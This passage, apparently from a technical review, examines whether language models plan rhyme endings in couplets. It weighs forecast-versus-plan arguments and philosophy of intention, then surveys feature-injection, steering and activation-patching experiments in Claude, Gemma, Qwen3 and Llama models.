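| "rabbit" | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| "habit" | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

A model that predicts the next words from its forecast averages over the possible endings:

$$P(\text{was like a}) = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.52$$

Now let researchers swap the forecast, so that "rabbit" has a probability of 0.1 and "habit" 0.9. The same calculation gives

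$$P(\text{was like a}) = 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.17$$

The edit has cut the use of "was like a", several words before the rhyme, by about two-thirds. The model has used only which phrases tend to come before each ending, and no step in the calculation selects a phrase in order to reach "habit".

The new phrases also make the new ending more likely, as Maar and colleagues' definition of successful planning requires. A reader who sees only the second line, without its last word, and starts with even odds on "rabbit" and "habit" would give "habit" a probability of $0.9/(0.2+0.9)$, or 0.82, after "was a" and $0.1/(0.8+0.1)$, or 0.11, after "was like a". Before the swap, the model writes "was a" 48% of the time, so the reader's average probability for "habit" is 0.45. After the swap, it writes "was a" 83% of the time, and the average rises to 0.70.

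A forecast would therefore pass a regeneration test. It would also meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since a single representation would cause both the later word and a context that suits it. These definitions exclude traces the model doesn't use and states that affect only the final word, but they still count a forecast as a plan if the model uses it.

The two accounts separate when the text and the target disagree. Suppose that researchers leave the original forecast in place and force the model to continue from "His hunger was a". Bayes' rule gives

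$$P(\text{rabbit} \mid \text{was a}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

The forecast now gives "habit" a higher probability than "rabbit", and the model might finish with "was a nasty habit". If the model is holding "rabbit" as a target, the probability of "rabbit" stays near 0.6. The model then has to write a different line that ends in "rabbit", such as "His hunger was a match for any rabbit".

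Researchers can also combine the swap with the disturbance, as in the last column of the table of accounts. After swapping the value for "habit" to 0.9, they force the model to write "was like a", which suits "rabbit". A forecast of "habit" then falls to 0.53, while a held target stays near 0.9 and the model might write "was like a costly habit".

The gap depends on how confident the model was initially. If the original forecast gave "rabbit" 0.99, forcing "was a" would lower it only to 0.96, which an experimenter could easily mistake for a held target. Lowering the forecast to about two-thirds would require inserted words that are 50 times as likely before "habit" as before "rabbit". A weak disturbance therefore can't distinguish a plan from a confident forecast. Neither can one that makes "rabbit" impossible, because the model would abandon a plan too.

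A language model's only input is the text so far, so it can't distinguish a "was a" that researchers inserted from one it wrote itself. If it ends on "rabbit" 60% of the time after the forced phrase, it must do the same after writing the phrase unprompted. Forcing words lets researchers study phrases the model would rarely write and compare edited and unedited runs on identical text.

Researchers therefore can't take the 0.8 and 0.1 in the example from the model's own couplets. If they did, Bayes' rule would return the frequencies with which the model ends each kind of line, whatever process produced them. They need an independent estimate of how strongly "was a" suggests "habit", for instance from a reader who sees only the second line. A forecast should shift about as much as that estimate implies, and a held target much less.

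Ordinary samples don't reveal the order of events inside the model either. A model could write "was like a" 52% of the time without representing an ending, then write "rabbit" 92% of the time after that phrase and 25% of the time after "was a". Its couplets would have the same frequencies as those in the table above. Only editing the model's earlier state could show whether a representation of the ending had influenced the phrase.

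### A forecast of what an author intends

The forecast in the example uses "was a" as evidence about the last word. A more sophisticated forecast could estimate which word the poet is aiming for and how the poet would lead up to it. A good predictor of couplets might do this, because most of the text a language model learns from has human authors, and poets often have a rhyme in mind before they reach it.

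Suppose that such a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to the author aiming for "rabbit", and the line then takes an awkward turn. If the forecaster treats the awkward phrase as a slip rather than evidence about the author's aim, the probability stays at 0.6, and it predicts that the author will choose words that get the line back on course. The model writes what it predicts, so it writes those words. When researchers swap the target, the intermediate tokens change to suit the new one, and the new target survives a disturbance, just as it would with a plan.

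One response is that plans and forecasts are then no longer distinct. Bratman explains intention by its role. An intention guides later conduct, requires the agent to work out how to carry it out, rules out some options and is not readily reconsidered. A forecast of what a determined author would write would play the corresponding role in producing the couplet. If so, calling it "only a forecast" would add nothing that an experiment could confirm. The model is also, in effect, the author whose next words it predicts, because its predictions become the text.

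Some philosophers hold that intending to do something is, or at least involves, a special kind of belief that one will do it. Alonso (2020), in *Planning on a Prior Intention*, calls this view doxasticism. On this view, a state that predicts the model's own output could still be an intention. Anscombe's account of what people know about their own intentional actions also allows a state to both represent an action and cause it. Schwenkler, in *Understanding 'Practical Knowledge'*, quotes her description of such knowledge as "the cause of what it understands".

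In a language model, a state that helps to cause what it represents isn't necessarily a plan. The simple forecast in the numerical example does this too, yet it stops predicting "rabbit" as soon as the text favours another word.

The other response is that the distinction still holds. Alonso contrasts doxasticism with conativism, which treats intention as an attitude distinct from belief that need not involve believing that one will act. A conativist can accept that a forecast and a plan produce the same couplets and still maintain that they are different states. The difference should show when evidence about the author changes. If the prompt described a careless poet who often missed the rhyme, a forecaster would expect a missed rhyme and write one, while a model with its own aim of completing the couplet would have no such reason to miss.

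Even this test would be hard to interpret, because the model might take the description of the poet as an instruction and plan a bad rhyme. Researchers would have to vary the model's task separately from its evidence about how the author writes, but a prompt usually changes both.

Training gives some reason to expect forecasts rather than plans. A model learning from existing text is given the correct earlier words whatever it predicted. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still has "an". Hanna and Ameisen cite Bachmann and Nagarajan's (2024) suggestion that this reduces the pressure to plan. They add that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may increase the pressure, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. Still, a model trained only on existing text could learn to forecast authors who plan, and reinforcement learning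 could strengthen the same forecasting mechanisms. The training method makes one account more or less likely for a given model, but it doesn't establish whether a state found by a probe is a plan or a forecast.

In the couplet experiments, editing a rhyme can distinguish a plan from a forecast that treats each new word as evidence about the ending, but not from a forecast of an author who will reach the intended rhyme regardless. It is therefore easier here to count the second kind of forecast as a plan. Testing whether the model has aims of its own, and not just a good model of a poet, would require different experiments.

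### What the state at the newline cannot record

The prompt completely determines the model's state at the newline, because random sampling begins with the first token of the second line and can't affect earlier positions. So when Maar and colleagues sample 50 second lines for one first line, the model has the same state at the newline all 50 times. If 30 of the lines end in "rabbit" and 20 in "habit", nothing at the newline can distinguish the 30 from the 20.

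The state can only record candidates and their weights, such as 0.6 for "rabbit" and 0.4 for "habit". Even a perfect probe would give the same answer for all 50 lines, and its best answer, "rabbit", would be right 60% of the time. This limit disappears if the model always takes the most probable token, because the prompt then fixes the last word. So probe accuracies from sampled and unsampled text are not directly comparable.

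This also makes it odd to speak of a target held at 0.6, because a person who has settled on "rabbit" doesn't hold it at 0.6. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes planning as sometimes a matter of settling on one of several equally attractive options. A model can't settle on different words in different samples at the newline, because nothing there varies between samples. Unless it favours "rabbit" so heavily that nearly every sample ends with it, the model can settle on a particular word only later, once the random draws have made the lines differ.

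Bratman describes a game that resembles the undecided state. A player guides one missile towards each of two targets and knows that the game will shut down if both are about to be hit. Trying for both is sensible, because each shot is difficult and hitting either target earns a reward. But the player can't rationally intend to hit target 1 and also intend to hit target 2, since he knows he can't do both. Nothing favours either target, so Bratman's argument implies that he doesn't intend to hit either one, although he is trying to hit each. Similarly, a newline state that favours words suited to "rabbit" and words suited to "habit" at the same time would influence the line without committing the model to either ending.

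The state could still contain a plan for the rhyme family. Just as Bratman's traveller has settled on the flight and left the journey to the airport open, a model could commit at the newline to ending with a word that rhymes with "it" and choose between "rabbit" and "habit" at later tokens. All 50 samples would then share the plan, even though they ended with different words. A test at the newline may therefore find a commitment to a rhyme family even if a test for an individual word finds only weights.

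The newline state doesn't change as the line proceeds, so any revision of a forecast has to happen at later positions, where the model can combine information from the newline with the words written since. After "was like a", the state at the latest token could give "rabbit" a probability of 0.92, while the newline state still gave it 0.6. To find out whether the model has committed to a particular word, researchers would have to read and edit these later states too, and compare samples whose wording has already diverged.

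## Changing the last word by editing an earlier state

A target that can be read from a model's internal state counts as a plan only if that state causes the model to write the target later. Ma and Rui define readability and causal effect separately. In their terms, a position and layer hold a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe decodes the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. The same location is a "causally active planning site" only if inserting the state from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

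The change also has to be specific. Almost any damage to a model's state could stop it from writing "rabbit", so losing the expected word is weak evidence. If researchers insert a representation of "green" and the line then ends in "green", a word the first line gave the model no reason to choose, general damage can't explain the result.

### "Rabbit", "habit" and "green"

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace the word "rabbit" back to the newline. In the graph, rhyme features for "eet", "it" and "et" on the word "it" activate features at the newline for candidate endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then activate features at the end of the line that make the model more likely to write "rabbit". If the graph accurately describes the model itself, changing the candidate features at the newline should change the last word.

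Lindsey and colleagues first kept the existing second line, edited features at the newline before it, and measured how the probabilities for the final word changed. Some edits turned down the features for planned words or rhyme sounds, and others added features for different words or sounds. The edits strongly affected these probabilities. The researchers then repeated the edits and let the model write a new second line, drawing 500 samples for each edit.

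When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model ended its line with "habit", the other candidate at the newline, so the line still rhymed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that injecting "green" instead led the model to write a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

The injection result is more striking, because the model's line no longer had the rhyme that the prompt required. But the suppression is better evidence of how the model normally works, since it acts on features that were already active. That evidence is still imperfect, because holding features at negative values can actively push the model away from "rabbit". Setting them to exactly zero would show more clearly how much the model had relied on them.

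Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence because their procedure guarantees some of the internal effects. It holds the edited features at fixed values up to a chosen layer. Below that layer, some internal effects must agree with the attribution graph, whether or not the graph describes the model well, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the model will write "green".

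They also tried the injection on a random sample of 25 poems, using features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The table shows how the lines end in two of the poems they list as successes:

| First line | Original second line | With "green" injected | With "rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the moon, ending in "light" | Ends in "night" | Ends in "verdant green" | Ends in "a lone white rabbit" |
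| About rain, ending in "fall" | Ends in "all" | Ends in "wet and green" | Ends in "a timid hare" |

Neither injected word rhymes with these first lines, so an unedited model would almost never end a line with either. The 70% rate is therefore a large effect, though the sample is small. If the researchers injected each word once into each poem, 70% is 35 lines out of 50, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 81%.

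The last entry in the table counts as a success even though it ends in "hare". The "rabbit" feature may represent the animal and leave the choice of word open, which would fit the earlier observation that such features respond to a topic. If the successes include other near-synonyms, the rate for the exact word is below 70%.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may have no features for some planned words, or that the model may not always plan. The injection test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it supplies a feature whether or not the model had one of its own. If injecting "green" makes a line end in that word in a poem where nobody found a planned word, that shows only that later steps can use the feature when researchers add it.

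### Steering 23 models between rhyme families

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the model is proprietary. The method also takes a lot of compute. Maar and colleagues note that training a cross-layer transcoder for even one modest model takes days on a powerful GPU. They used steering vectors instead, which require only some example lines and access to the model's internal states.

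Their 23 models come from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and range from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Nearly all come in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ing", "-air", "-oat" and "-ight", and arranged them in 20 ordered pairs, so that each family was the starting point of two pairs and the target of two others.

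Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers calculated the steering vectors from 85 of these and kept the other 20 for testing, so that a vector could not carry details of the lines it was tested on. Vectors worked better when no single rhyme word dominated the training lines, so for some families the researchers used a new set with five lines for each of 17 different words.

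Each test line had 50 steered second lines, which made 1,000 couplets for each pair of rhyme families and 20,000 for each model. One example, from Gemma 2 9B, begins "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing". The model ended the couplet on "sing" without steering and on "light" when steered towards "-ight".

Maar and colleagues compare two rates. The unsteered rate is how often the model's second line rhymes with the first. The steered rate is how often the second line ends in the target rhyme family, even though the first line still ends in the old one. The unsteered rate is a reasonable benchmark because a model that often fails to rhyme will also often miss a rhyme that researchers steer it toward.

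The steered rate was comparable to the unsteered rate in 21 of the 23 models. It was substantially lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed least consistently even without steering. Larger models generally rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. Because the models split words into tokens differently, the researchers repeated the comparison using only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model, and the results hardly changed.

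These figures come from the best layer and position for each model and pair. If the researchers used the test lines to choose them, the rates are somewhat inflated. The 1,000 couplets for each pair also come from only 20 first lines, so they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. But selection and chance could hardly raise the success rate of an ineffective edit to a model's ordinary rhyming rate, let alone in 21 models.

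The selection does affect the scope of the claim, which is that almost every model has some place near the end of the first line where a single edit redirects the rhyme. In most models that place is the rhyme cue, not the newline. The result is therefore consistent with Jacopin, who patched the newline at every layer in open models of at most 2.6 billion parameters. The patch changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it.

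The effect doesn't depend much on how researchers build the vector. In the most capable models, Maar and colleagues could steer with an average over a few examples, or even with a single pair of lines. They also built a vector from a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder. It breaks a state into features and reconstructs the same state from them. In Gemma 2 9B they found one feature that tends to respond to words rhyming with "night" and another for words rhyming with "deep". They gave the model a first line ending in "weep" and added the difference between these two features at the newline. The second line then ended in an "-ight" word in 832 of 1,000 samples. This result comes from one prompt, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the added vector, but the features came from a separate training process rather than from the couplet lines used for the main result.

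### A single word is harder to change than a family

Steering towards "-ight" leaves dozens of possible words. Maar and colleagues were much less successful when they tried to steer towards one particular word, as Lindsey and colleagues had done.

They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 ending in "light", with first lines that strongly suggested the intended word. They then generated 500 second lines from each first line and kept only the first lines that produced the right word at least 80% of the time, which left a handful for each word. From these they calculated a steering vector for the newline and applied it after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

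Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models grow, and that a larger model such as Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore respond better. The difference between their two models is consistent with this, but the experiment put single words at a disadvantage in other ways. The vectors came from a few prompts rather than 85 lines. "Night" and "light" also rhyme, so subtracting one average from the other removes much of what the two states have in common, and the resulting vector represents a finer distinction. The test used only one prompt. Separating the effect of size from these other factors would require using the same method on models of several sizes, with many pairs of words.

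Another possibility is that, at the end of the first line, these models have settled on a rhyme family but not yet on a word. An edit there could then easily change the family but have only a limited effect on the choice between "night" and "light", which the model would make later. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

### Rhyme features in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen returned to individual features, this time in open models. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics. Five smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, then completed the couplets, taking the most probable token at each step. The researchers looked up the sounds in a pronouncing dictionary and counted a rhyme as perfect if the vowel and the final consonants both matched. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed perfectly in about 60% of couplets, and in about 80%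 it met a looser standard that requires only the vowel to match, as in "craze" and "page".

To steer these models, the researchers first had to find the features that represent a rhyme. Qwen3 combines one feature for the vowel in a sound such as "-ayed" with another for the final "d", and doesn't seem to have a single feature for the whole sound. The researchers searched automatically for features that respond most strongly to short tokens, where at least seven of the top ten tokens begin with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. They judged that most of the features they found were relevant to rhyme, but that the search missed many rhyme features.

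They then swapped each couplet's rhyme features for those of a random couplet with a different rhyme, using their multipliers of −3 and 7, and let the model write. In the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40% of the new lines rhymed perfectly with the new sound. Up to 60% matched its vowel, although some of those matches will be due to chance because English has few vowel sounds.

A steered rate of 40% is a fairly strong result. It is about two-thirds of the model's ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%, even though the model can still attend to the original rhyme word. It is also far above the rate of less than 10% in their story experiment. They conclude that the larger Qwen3 models plan ahead when they complete couplets.

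The 40% probably understates how much the state at the end of the first line can influence the last word. Any rhyme feature that the search missed stayed at its original value and kept supporting the old rhyme. Maar and colleagues instead used an average difference between states, which changes everything that separates the two rhyme families, including whatever no feature captures. They also tested Qwen3 models, and their steered rates came close to the unsteered ones. The gap between the two studies therefore seems to reflect the difference in methods at least as much as a limit of the models. For the same reason, the weaker steering that Hanna and Ameisen found below 8 billion parameters doesn't show that smaller models have no usable representation of the rhyme.

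### What a changed last word rules out

All three studies changed the ending of a line by editing a state several words earlier. In the models and places where this worked, the result rules out the account that the edited state is an unused trace. It is consistent with each of the other accounts, because an edit can change the last word in more than one way.

Let $e$ be the edit, $t$ the target and $c$ the words that the model writes in between. The probability that the line ends on the target is a sum over all the ways the middle of the line could go:

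$$P(t \mid e) = \sum_c P(c \mid e)\, P(t \mid c, e)$$

An edit can raise the total through the first factor, by changing which middles the model writes, or through the second, by making the target more likely after the same middle. Studies that report only how often the target appears measure the total.

A researcher who counts only endings could see almost the same success rate after two different edits, even if only one of them directly affects the last word. Suppose a model writes one of two middles, each half of the time, and the target follows either with a probability of 0.1. An edit that raises this probability to 0.7 for both middles takes the total from 0.1 to 0.7 without changing any earlier word. Now suppose the target follows one middle with a probability of 0.9 and never follows the other. An edit that makes the favourable middle more common, from 10% of lines to 80%, takes the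 total from 0.09 to 0.72 with no direct effect on the last word.

In Hanna and Ameisen's sentence about the capital of Texas, only the second factor can change. If researchers replaced the early representation of Austin with one of Sacramento, the model would still write "is", then "Sacramento". Since "is" fits before any capital, the model doesn't need to change that word to prepare for a particular one.

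Lindsey and colleagues did a similar swap in a different experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and it activates features for Texas before answering. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The edited state controls the output, but it represents a step in working out the answer rather than a word the model is preparing to write.

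The couplet results could have the same explanation. In Lindsey and colleagues' tests on the existing second line, editing the model's state at the newline changed the probability of the last word even though the words before it stayed the same. So at least part of the effect reaches the last word without passing through the words before it. This would also happen if the model stored a candidate rhyme and did nothing with it until the line was nearly over.

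## Whether the edited state holds a target or only the rhyme cue

The last word of the first line sets the rhyme. If researchers edit the model's state at that word, they change what the second line has to rhyme with, so the second line will end in a new rhyme even if the model chooses its last word only when it gets there.

Suppose the model improvises when given the prompt "She felt a sudden sense of fright,". It writes "and hoped that someone would" without representing any rhyme. When it needs a last word, an attention head copies the sound from the end of the first line. If researchers have replaced the state at "fright" with the state at "fear" from another run, the head copies the sound of "fear", and the line ends in "appear", as it would have if the prompt had ended in "fear". The patch works even though the model didn't represent "appear" or any other ending until it needed one.

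Many successful patches are nearly equivalent to changing the prompt. Ma and Rui print one successful completion for each of their five pairs of prompts, and four of the five completions come from patches at layers 0 to 2 on the last word of the first line. At these early layers, the state at that position is still largely the encoding of the word itself.

Maar and colleagues reason that if a position held no planning representation, an edit there could not predictably change a later rhyme. The improvising model is a counterexample, because an edit to the rhyme cue predictably changes its rhyme. This matters for their main result because steering at the last word, typically in the lower layers, is the only kind that works in all 23 of their models. Hanna and Ameisen also swapped rhyme features at the end of the first line. Neither result counts against planning. By the middle layers, the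 state at "fright" could already contain "night" as a candidate ending, but changing the rhyme from that position can't show whether it does.

### What an edit at the newline adds

An edit at the newline leaves the rhyme cue unchanged, so later tokens can still attend to "fright". If the second line now rhymes with "fear" instead, the new rhyme must have come from the newline. Because a line break has no sound of its own, earlier layers must have moved information about the rhyme there before the model wrote any of the second line, which is a kind of preparation.

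What they moved could still be just the sound of the cue. The table compares three possibilities for the newline and what each predicts.

| What later tokens take from the newline | Give the rhyme cue a different rhyme, in an early layer | Give the newline a different rhyme | Edit the newline to favour another word with the same rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rhyme | New rhyme | No change | No change |
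| The sound of the cue | New rhyme | New rhyme | No change |
| A chosen word | New rhyme | New rhyme | The other word |

All three predict the same result for an edit at the cue. A newline edit that changes the rhyme rules out the first row, but only an edit between words in one rhyme family can distinguish a copied sound from a chosen word. Even that comparison is imperfect, because first lines that lead to "night" usually differ in subject from first lines that lead to "light". A newline state that held a sound and a subject could therefore favour one word over the other without containing either.

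### The position sweep in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the carrot couplet, Lindsey and colleagues applied their edit from "rabbit" and "habit" to "green" at one position in the prompt at a time and measured the probability of a different last word. According to Jacopin's account, the edit had an effect only at the newline, the only position where the features for the candidate words were active.

The result suggests that the state at the newline in this model holds words and not just a sound. If later tokens used that state only as a rhyme cue, injecting "green" should have produced endings such as "seen". Instead, the model ended its line in "green". Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the ending to "habit", which is in the same rhyme family, as predicted in the last row of the table.

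But the sweep doesn't show that the rhyme cue is unimportant. The researchers moved features for whole words between positions, while their attribution graph has features for sounds, not words, at "it". Editing those sound features would be a different experiment and might well change the rhyme. The sweep also covers only one poem.

### A late look back in Qwen3

A model can rhyme without using the newline at all, and Hanna and Ameisen describe how the larger Qwen3 models seem to do it. They took up to 100 successful couplets from each model and traced the rhyme word back through its transcoder features. One couplet from the 14-billion-parameter model begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The process has five steps:

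1. The model begins the second line with little sign of preparing a rhyme.
2. About halfway through the line, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These features direct attention back to the last word of the first line, where the model has "end of line" features that mark the place.
4. Attention copies features for the sound "-ayed" from that word into the second line.
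5. The sound features stay active until the model writes a rhyming word, "laid". The "end of line" features then make it stop.

Attribution graphs treat the model's attention pattern as fixed, so they can't show why a head attends to one place and not another. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tested steps 2 and 3 by intervening. They set the "end of line" features at the end of the first line to −5 times their normal values. All the models above 0.6 billion parameters then rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets that they had all rhymed correctly before. The text stayed fluent, so the edit hadn't simply damaged the models. Hanna and Ameisen also strengthened, early in the second line, the features for an approaching line end, and the rhyme came more than two words sooner. Weakening those features made rhymes much rarer.

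In this circuit, the rhyme sound stays at the cue until the model copies it. This explains how editing sound features at the end of the first line can redirect about 40% of couplets in the larger models even though no target exists when the second line begins. The model could still prepare the rhyme a short distance ahead, because the copied sound is available for several tokens before the rhyming word. In a minority of couplets, the researchers also found a feature for a particular word, such as "night", active just before the phrase "in the night".

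If this account is right, replacing the state at the newline in a Qwen3 model should do almost nothing to the rhyme.

### The newline in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui ran that test on Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, along with Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Their five pairs of first lines end in "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", "grief" and "pain", and "fright" and "fear". Each prompt also contains the first three words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they". For each layer and position, they sampled 20 second lines per pair, or 100 in total.

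In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of lines. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Below layer 30, the rhyme depends on the state at the last word, and above it, on the state at the newline.

They found no handoff in any other model. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word remained effective across the layers, while patching the newline had almost no effect in any of them. They also replaced the states at every layer of a position at once:

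| Model | Lines that take the donor's rhyme after a patch at the last word | After a patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching the newline in Gemma-3-27B creates a conflict, because the last word still sounds like "fright" while the newline carries activations from the "fear" run. The next line's rhyme follows the patched newline two-thirds of the time. In the other models, it nearly always follows the last word. The smallest Qwen3 model follows the newline 7% of the time, but this is probably noise, since it used the donor's rhyme only 1% of the time after a patch at the cue itself.

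The test used only five pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the 63% rate runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs range from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui also chose layer 33 because it had the highest rate, which tends to inflate the estimate, although the all-layer rate of 67% involves no such choice. The difference between models is much larger than any of these uncertainties, since the interval for the newline rate in the other models does not extend above 21% at any layer.

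A second method gave the same result with more data. Ma and Rui built steering vectors for ten rhyme families, using 100 lines for each. Steering at the newline redirected 85% to 95% of lines in Gemma-3-27B between layers 30 and 40, and had no detectable effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Patching Gemma's separate comma token had almost no effect, so the handoff is specifically to the newline, not to whichever token follows the rhyme word.

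Maar and colleagues compared the same two positions. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, and even in those models it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word. The two studies used different prompts but gave the same result for Gemma3 27B. Across both studies, newline edits work in a model with 9 billion parameters but fail in others with 12 billion and 70 billion, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Ma and Rui leave open what in Gemma's design or training might be responsible.

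Even in these two models, the newline isn't the only source of the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that read from the direction of their steering vector. Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and to the newline. Maar and colleagues suggest that newline steering is weaker because some information reaches the second line directly from the unedited last word.

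One experiment blocked Gemma3 27B's attention to the last word of the first line, the newline, or both. The model rhymed poorly when it could attend to neither, but well when it could attend to either. The block on the last word presumably applied only to tokens in the second line, since otherwise the newline could not have received the rhyme. So Gemma3 27B usually follows the newline when the two positions conflict, but can do without it when the last word is available.

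### Five heads that carry the rhyme

Ma and Rui next looked for the attention heads that carry rhyme information to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time, in layers 27 to 45, had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by their attention weight from the newline to the last word of the first line. The top three were head 4 in layer 30 (0.99) and heads 14 and 15 in layer 28 (0.97 and 0.95).

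Patching those three heads together still produced almost no donor rhymes. Adding head 5 in layer 30 and head 29 in layer 28, the other two of the top five, raised the rate to 46%. Three heads can therefore attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word and still not be enough, even together, to determine the rhyme.

That patch has a flaw as evidence for a route from the cue to the newline, because a head's output in the donor run reflects everything different about that run. Ma and Rui used path patching to isolate the route:

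1. Run the clean prompt, replacing only the state at the last word of the first line with the donor's. Save what each chosen head then writes at the newline.
2. Run the clean prompt again with its own last word intact. At the newline, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with the saved ones.

Any effect in the second run must have travelled from the last word through those heads to the newline. With the five heads, 57% of lines ended with the donor's rhyme, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Adding more heads didn't raise the rate, and with 15 it fell to 32%.

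They used the ranking to choose which heads to test and didn't try every combination, so they could have missed a head that matters but ranks low because it divides its attention among several words. The 90% estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only five prompt pairs, and its upper limit exceeds 100%. But the experiment does show that a few heads can carry the rhyme from the cue to the newline before the second line begins.

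### A sound or a word

In Gemma, there is good evidence that the newline can determine the rhyme, but much less that it holds a chosen word.

Ma and Rui count a patch as successful if the line ends in the donor's rhyme family. The model could end on "appear" whether the newline held the sound of "fear" or the word "appear" itself, and both cases would count as successes. Their path patching shows that the information comes from the cue, but not what form it takes. By layer 28 the state at "fear" might already contain candidate endings, which the five heads would then copy along with the sound.

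They also patched the MLP outputs at the newline, but this redirected none of the lines. These MLPs could be where the model turns a copied sound into a candidate word. If later tokens relied on that word, the patch might have changed the rhyme. The result fits somewhat better with later tokens relying on the copied sound itself, although the patch left the original sound in the newline's state, where it could have outweighed the new outputs.

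A feature in Gemma2 9B indicates more directly what the newline contains. In 100 couplets, Maar and colleagues found that the feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" is also active on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line. Since both lines end in an "-ight" word, the model seems to represent the sound at the newline when another rhyme is due, rather than just carrying each word's sound over to the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at the newline doesn't work, a similar feature responds to "-ight" words but not to the newline after them.

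This feature represents a rhyme family, so it is evidence that the model prepares a sound. The best available test of whether it prepares a specific word is the attempt by Maar and colleagues to steer between "night" and "light" at the newline. Steering should have had no effect if the newline state held only the sound, but it had some effect in both models they tried. However, the steering vectors came from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so they would also have captured a difference in subject. Steering towards the subject of darkness, combined with a rhyme in "-ight", could be enough to favour "night".

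A cleaner test would use first lines that match in rhyme and subject but still lead the model to different endings. Such pairs may be hard to find, because the model is unlikely to produce different endings for two lines that agree on everything that makes one ending more likely than another.

### A null result in smaller models

In a September 2026 preprint, Jacopin reports position sweeps on four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He combined the models with different transcoders and rhyme families to make seven test cases. In each, he gave the model a four-line poem that stopped just before the last word. One stops at "And found a hidden passage", after a line ending in "about". He then applied a suppress-and-inject edit at successive positions in the prompt, injecting a word with a different rhyme, such as "around".

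In all seven cases, the edit worked at only one position, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That position was the last token of the prompt in six cases and the token before it in the other, but never the newline. Editing there raised the probability of the injected word from almost zero to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In the Qwen3 models the probability stayed below 0.01, too low to change their output much. He also analysed 444 combinations of a prompt and an injected rhyme from earlier sweeps. The edit had a detectable effect in 247 of them, always at the last token.

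An edit at the last token acts directly on the next word, which in these prompts is the rhyme. Jacopin found that even random edits have most of their influence there, so the location of the peak is weak evidence about planning. The lack of any effect at the newline is more informative, but that result depends on which features he edited. He selected features by the words they make more likely, so his edits would have missed a plan stored in another form. His search for rhyme-related features at the newline, which found no concentration of them, would have missed it too.

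In these prompts, the model also had only the rhyme left to write. When he made an edit at the newline and let the model write a whole line, the injected word tended to appear at the start of the line, and the rhyme did not change.

In his strongest test, which uses no features, he wrote pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for its last word, which set the rhyme for the fourth. He replaced the state at the newline after line 3, at every layer, with the state from the other poem and let the model write line 4. Because the poems were otherwise the same up to that point, the patch could transfer only the effects of the changed word. He generated 60 lines for each combination of seven pairings and three random seeds, for a total of 1,260.

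With the patch, 11 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. A difference that small could easily be chance ($p = 0.12$). Patching one layer at a time switched 10 lines to the other poem's rhyme. The patch didn't make the original rhyme less common either, as it appeared in 384 lines with the patch and 357 without.

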